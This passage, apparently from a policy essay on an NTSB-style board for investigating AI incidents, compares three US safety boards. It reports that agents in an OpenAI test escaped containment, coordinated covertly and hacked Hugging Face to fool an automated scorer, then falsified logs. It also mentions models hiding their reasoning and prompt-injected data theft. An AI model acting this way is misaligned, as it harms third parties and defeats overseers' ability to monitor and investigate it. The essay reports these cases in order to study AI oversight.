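The main danger is that a plaintiff gets neither the logs nor the board's conclusions, because the developer persuades the board to keep the logs confidential and the law keeps the conclusions out of court. To prevent this, an AI law could adopt the NTSB's trade-secret rule, which already allows disclosure in court under a protective order, and state that logs and the results of tests on the model count as facts rather than conclusions. GovAI's proposed safe harbor would protect the company itself, so it needs a stronger justification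 than a rule that only keeps a board's conclusions out of court.

### Reconstructing what an automated system did

Legal access is of little use if the records can't explain the incident. The NTSB has some experience with this problem. On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report used the vehicle's recorded data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the scene. The times are in seconds before impact:

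- **5.6:** Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7:** The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". With each switch the software discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path properly.
- **2.6:** The software classified her as a bicycle.
- **1.5:** It changed the classification to "unknown" and planned to steer around her.
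- **1.2:** It classified her as a bicycle again, recognised a collision risk and began a one-second pause before acting.
- **0.2:** The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow.
- **0.02:** The operator took hold of the steering wheel.

The data showed what the software did, but investigators needed Uber's design information to explain why. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the pause so that false alarms wouldn't cause hard braking. Volvo's emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

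The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of testing. A county prosecutor charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber was not charged. An AI company's employees might well notice that a no-blame investigation does not protect them from prosecution.

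Uber was a party to the Tempe investigation and supplied data. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Tesla also became a party, but it published its own account of the driver's behaviour while the investigation was still open. The NTSB removed the company as a party in April 2018 for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

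The NTSB finished the investigation anyway and published its report in 2020. But removal is a weak penalty for a company that cares more about the next week's news coverage than about its place in the inquiry. In 2024 the NTSB imposed a milder penalty on Boeing for giving reporters information about the flight 1282 investigation. Boeing stayed a party but lost access to the investigative material. Boeing has reason to care about such penalties because it expects to deal with the NTSB for decades. An AI developer facing a new board might not care, and the board would then have to rely on subpoenas.

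Investigators also need different records for a language-model agent than for a car. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are a developer's choices, such as the training data, learning methods, standing instructions and "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and they usually result from system or contextual factors.

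To test these explanations, investigators need three types of material:

- **Activity logs**, such as the user's instructions and the agent's actions and written reasoning.
- **System documentation and access**, so that they can learn how the developer built the agent and examine it themselves.
- **Tool information**, covering what the agent could use and how those tools worked.

Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading malicious instructions on a web page. The log would show the page and the agent's response. The documentation would show whether the developer had tried to filter such instructions, and the tool records would show why the agent had access to the data. An investigator with only the log might blame the web page and overlook the developer's role.

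The agent's written reasoning can mislead investigators, even though it is easy to read. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Developers may not know what caused an incident either. When a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial individually. To check that kind of explanation, investigators would need the training records and a way to run experiments.

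### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards reduced. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, but when the company announced the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it.

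OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. The team could see:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their written reasoning;
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged;
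- nine OpenAI researchers, whom they questioned in some depth.

The team found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone after the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. Locking away the answers to prevent another attack would therefore not have removed the motive.

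OpenAI was fairly generous with its help, but it gave the team less access than METR wanted. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set, and the team substantially revised its report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The team got the transcripts and interviews, but could not run the main model or search its training data.

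| What the investigation left open | Why | What a legal power would have added |
|---|---|---|
| How the behaviour arose in training | Outside the agreed scope | A subpoena for training records and testimony |
| Earlier use of message boards, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July | A scope set by the board, and a subpoena for the system records |
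| How the main model would act in similar situations | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | A right of inspection, if the law expressly covered running a model |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were adequate | Outside the agreed scope | A subpoena for internal assessments, and a no-blame finding on any failure |
| Some figures and quotations | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Control over publication, subject to trade-secret rules |

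The bar on using a board's conclusions in damages suits would not have forced OpenAI to hand over any documents. It might have made OpenAI more willing to accept a wider scope, since Hugging Face couldn't have used those conclusions to claim damages. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered events before and after the attack, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check it.

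Dependence on an invitation also affects the investigators. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that a tough report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This is a strong argument for subpoena power, because a board that can compel access doesn't have to worry about being invited back. Perez likewise argues that authorities and independent evaluators should have enforceable access to evidence.

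No legal power could have recovered lost evidence, though. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. About 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, but all the cases the team found were small experiments. The agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. The team thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. The NTSB doesn't have to consider whether an aircraft deliberately altered its own flight recorder. AI developers would have to store logs where their agents can't reach them, and do so before anything goes wrong, so GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data may matter as much as a subpoena.

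The amount of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the team had AI agents do much of the reading, and people sometimes took a while to catch the agents' mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. A board could use another company's model, but it would have to pay for the computing, which OpenAI gave the team for free. The team valued that computing at roughly $400,000, nearly 3% of the CSB's annual budget.

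## Whether a board without enforcement power would change anything and survive

An AI board with full access to a developer's logs and training records could still only publish its conclusions and recommend action, whereas Ortega's agency could give orders. The case for a separate board therefore depends on whether companies and regulators would follow recommendations they are free to ignore, and whether the board would last long enough to make many. The NTSB and the CSB have decades of experience with both questions, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government loosely modelled on the NTSB and disbanded in January 2025, has about three years.

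### How often recipients follow the advice

Anyone can refuse a safety recommendation from either board, but the law requires some federal officials to respond in writing and give reasons for any refusal. The transportation secretary has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The EPA administrator and the labor secretary have 180 days to answer the CSB. Private companies don't have to reply to either board.

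The boards grade the responses and eventually close each recommendation. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026) lists 131 new recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent. That year the board also closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, a success rate of about 88% across those two groups. The FAA's record is worse, according to InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, which analysed recommendations since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter of those sent to the FAA had either ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

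The Chemical Safety Board has closed 927 (88%) of its 1,054 recommendations, according to a counter on its *RSS Feeds* page, but "closed" includes recommendations that recipients refused. The board's *Recommendations Statistics* breaks down the outcomes as of 2017. For 523 (87%) of the 599 recommendations closed by then, the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or took an acceptable alternative. The board closed 23 because the recipient acted unacceptably or never replied. Most of the rest no longer applied.

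These are good numbers for advice that nobody has to take, but they probably overstate the boards' influence. Each board grades its own success, and one that asked for easy changes would score well. Some companies would also have fixed the problem after an explosion without a recommendation. Acceptance can be very slow. In March 2026, the CSB closed a recommendation to California's governor and legislature that arose from a refinery fire in 2012, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

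### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In March, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations, which the transportation secretary acted on at once. The full investigation took a year and produced more than 19,000 pages of public evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airliners, and for failing to act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters.

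Most of the trouble has been over the recommendation that aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's signals and warns the crew. Since 2020, aircraft in most controlled airspace have had to broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In. The NTSB had recommended it before the collision. In a simulation of the accident, it warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds, and it warned the helicopter crew at 48 seconds.

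In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). An agency can get this rating for disagreeing with a recommendation, proposing an alternative the board thinks inadequate, or acting too slowly. The FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in several cities and issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart, but it did not say whether it would write a rule requiring ADS-B In. Its administrator had said in July that the agency could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

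In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The House voted on it under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 four NTSB members wrote that they could not support that bill, and the agency published a comparison of the bill with the NTSB's recommendations. After several weeks of meetings the committees rewrote the text, and the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) confirmed that the new version would address the recommendations. The House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. In mid-September the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, and some of the victims' families were still asking Congress to finish the legislation.

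The conditions for a recommendation could hardly have been better. The accident was the deadliest in US aviation since 2001, the investigation was thorough, and the regulator had clear authority to act. The NTSB still couldn't get the FAA to commit to its most prominent request. It did get a House bill rewritten within a month, despite having no power over its drafters. The quick response to the urgent recommendations also suggests that cost matters a good deal, since moving helicopters away from one airport is much cheaper than putting new equipment in thousands of aircraft.

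### Advice with no regulator to act on it

One objection to an AI board is that there would be no regulator like the FAA to turn its recommendations into rules that bind every company. The board would mostly send its recommendations to developers, who could reject them.

The collision weakens this objection a little, because a regulator with full authority can also reject or ignore a board's recommendations. The objection remains, though, because the ALERT Act relies on orders to the FAA and two departments. If Congress wanted to act on an AI board's advice, it would first have to find an agency to give the order to, or else write technical requirements for AI models into the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

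Publicity can get a company to act on recommendations that a board has no power to enforce. In August 2025 the CSB publicly criticised Didion Milling for ignoring nine recommendations that followed a 2017 disaster at its plant. Within about a month the company had told the board that it had carried them out or intended to (Coyle, 2025, *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*). The same method has so far failed with Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, exploded in 2021 and killed a worker. The company didn't answer the board's letters, including one sent after it had pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the explosion (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026, *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations*). Publicity may not sway a company that ignores the board even after a criminal conviction.

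Frontier developers are probably easier to embarrass than a resin manufacturer. There are only a few, the public knows their names, and they sell to businesses and governments that care about security. But embarrassment works best when the fix demands little of the company. If a board advised developers to stop training a certain kind of agent until they could keep it from tampering with its own logs, a company that complied would fall behind any competitor that didn't. It might refuse for that reason even if it thought the advice was right. A binding rule solves this problem by holding every developer to the same limit.

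A board can use industry standards to give its recommendations more weight without making them law. The CSB's recommendations often refer to standards that an industry already has. The board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page shows that, after an explosion at US Steel's Clairton plant, it called for written procedures in line with guidance such as NFPA 56, a fire and explosion standard from the National Fire Protection Association. A company that ignores a recognised standard may have trouble justifying its decision to a court or an insurer. AI has fewer mature standards, but an AI board could ask NIST to improve the voluntary practices it published in October.

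Insurers could also make cover conditional on following a board's advice, as Shneiderman hoped they might do for safer software generally. This would work only if developers wanted the insurance, and the largest may be rich enough to do without it. It might work better with the businesses that build AI models into their own products, which are much more numerous.

### The White House's attempts to close the CSB

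The CSB waited seven years for its first proper budget and has seldom been secure since. Its chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned in 2015 after members of both parties in Congress complained about his management. By 2022 the board had a backlog of more than a dozen overdue investigations, which it has since cleared. For about a year before February 2023 it had too few members for a quorum.

President Trump's administrations have repeatedly tried to abolish the CSB. According to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026), five budget requests since 2017 would have eliminated the agency. The fiscal 2027 request is the sixth. King & Spalding explained that the fiscal 2026 request, published in May 2025, included only the money needed to close the board. If Congress had agreed, the CSB would have closed by October 2026.

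The White House budget office gave two reasons, quoted in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board* (Dake, 2026). The office considers the CSB "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's control of the executive branch, and it thinks the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. John Bresland, a former chair, replied that those two agencies look for violations of particular standards, while the CSB looks for root causes and publishes them for everyone. His answer is close to what the Senate committee wrote in 1990, and it seems right about how the work is divided. It doesn't settle whether the extra work is worth $14 million a year, but preventing a single explosion could easily save more than that.

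The president can't close the CSB on his own because it exists by statute. *CSB and the 119th Congress* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) pointed out that the administration instead had to ask Congress to stop funding it. Congress refused. For fiscal 2026, the House proposed cutting the board's budget to $8.2 million, the Senate proposed $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The bill passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

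People who work with dangerous chemicals helped bring this about. IHMM's *Chemical Safety Board Funding* (2026), from an institute for hazardous-materials professionals, describes lobbying both chambers of Congress alongside many other organisations. A board that can't fine anyone is easier for an industry to defend than a regulator, and plant managers get some benefit from reading about explosions at other plants. The CSB's lack of enforcement power may therefore have helped it survive, though one lobbying group's account of its own success is weak evidence.

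On 26 May 2026 a tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released a caustic liquid, killing 11 people. When CSB investigators arrived, the White House was again proposing to eliminate the agency's funding. Eight days after the accident, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, adding more than $5 million to bring the board's funding back up to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). She credited support from the Republican subcommittee chair, whose state, Idaho, has a large timber industry.

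That bill is not yet law. In September, Congress instead extended existing spending through 11 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) explains that the extension keeps agencies in this part of the budget at their 2026 funding levels, with a few exceptions. At the start of December 2026, the CSB is therefore still open and publishing. It has funding for another week and a good chance of receiving more.

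The CSB's membership may be the more serious problem. The terms of its two remaining members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, end in February 2027. Unless the Senate confirms replacements, the CSB could soon have a budget and about 40 staff but no members to adopt the staff's reports. A president who can't persuade Congress to abolish a board can achieve much the same result by not nominating members.

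### The NTSB and the president's power to dismiss

Nobody has seriously tried to close the NTSB, and its latest budget request thanks the president, the administration and Congress for their "steadfast support".

The NTSB's members are less secure than its funding. In May 2025, while the agency was investigating the Washington collision, the White House dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, and he sued. The letter the board sent to Congress the following February had four signatures, and the board has five seats.

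The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much harder to challenge. In June 2026, it ruled 6 to 3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Trump had acted lawfully in firing Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the decision overturned Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 precedent that had prevented presidents from removing members of such agencies at will. The FTC's law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", and the laws that created the NTSB and the CSB use almost the same words.

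A safety board member could argue that the ruling shouldn't apply because the FTC enforces the law, while a safety board only investigates, but anyone designing an AI board would be unwise to count on it. Under Markey's bill, for instance, a president might now be able to dismiss the other party's members on the first day and leave their seats empty, despite the limit of three seats per party.

Eight months after Brown's dismissal, the NTSB still blamed a federal agency for 67 deaths. Its career staff carried out the investigation, and staff directors approve most of its reports without a vote of the members. An AI law could copy this arrangement so that vacancies alone couldn't halt the board's work. The arrangement would do less to keep members who feared for their jobs from softening a report that criticised the White House's own AI policy.

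### The Cyber Safety Review Board

People were proposing an NTSB for computers well before the government created one. R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?* discusses a 2018 proposal by Paul Rosenzweig, who argued that such a board would need a threshold for deciding which attacks to review and should expect trouble getting victims to cooperate. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. It was an advisory body within the Department of Homeland Security, with members from federal agencies and private companies, and it had no subpoena power.

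Its best-known report, in 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service the previous summer. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened. Its chair, Robert Silvers, discussed that judgement in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. So a board without subpoena power, some of whose members worked in the same industry, could still produce a harsh report about one of the largest companies in the world.

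Others thought this was too much to rely on. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Tarah Wheeler told a Senate committee that the board should be a critical defence against Chinese and Russian attacks but did "not yet have the power to be" one. A month later, *Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin, Herr and colleagues, 2024) recommended establishing the board in law, partly to protect it from changes in political mood.

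Congress didn't do so in time. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials have linked to China and that had broken into American telephone companies. Because the department cleared out every committee at once, there is little reason to think the Microsoft report provoked the decision. Eight months later, Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, was still urging the administration to revive the board and improve its design.

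### Why the three boards fared differently

| | NTSB | CSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Executive order |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caseload | More than 1,300 new domestic cases a year | Six new investigations in fiscal 2025 | Three published reports in all |
| Annual budget | $145 million | $14 million | Relied on its parent department |
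| Who would miss it | Airlines, unions, passengers, victims' families | Plant workers, safety professionals, towns near plants | Mainly security specialists |
| What the White House did | Dismissed a member, supported funding | Asked Congress to close it | Dismissed every member |

The CSB's statute is the most convincing explanation for why it survived and the cyber board didn't. The same administration wanted to end both in the same year. It could end the cyber board with a memo, but it needed Congress's help to end the CSB and didn't get it.

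The NTSB has had a much easier time than the CSB, more plausibly because of its caseload and constituency than because of its statute or budget. It investigates accidents in every state, and members of Congress fly all the time. Both agencies have a statute, so that can't explain the difference, and a small budget doesn't seem to protect an agency from cuts, since the NTSB costs ten times as much. The CSB reaches far fewer places, but a lawmaker quickly defended it after the disaster in Longview, which she represents. Congress had already rejected every earlier request to close the CSB, so the disaster can't be the main reason it survived.

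Three cases aren't enough to establish much more than this. The NTSB has every advantage in the table and the cyber board had none, so almost any theory would fit them. Nearly all of the pressure also came from one president, and a different president might have targeted other agencies.

An AI board created by Markey's bill would have a basis in statute, but its constituency is harder to predict. The Longview mill is in a congressional district, and the dead had families there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company whose customers are scattered around the world, and few of them would think to call a member of Congress about it. In that respect, an AI board would be more like the cyber board than the CSB or the NTSB, at least until an AI incident killed people in a particular place.
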